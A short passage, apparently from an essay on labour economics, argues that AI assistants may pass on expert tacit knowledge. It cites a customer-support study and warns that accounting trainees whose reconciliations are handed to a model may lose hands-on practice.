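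The model's main weakness when applied to AI is that it assumes tacit knowledge passes only from person to person. If an assistant trained on the best accountants' decisions can teach some of their judgement to a trainee anywhere, it matters less who she works with. In the customer support study, workers who had followed the assistant closely were still faster when it stopped working, which suggests that people can learn this way. But those workers were handling real customers every day. An accounting trainee whose firm gives all its reconciliations to a model would get the assistant's advice but would not practise doing reconciliations herself.
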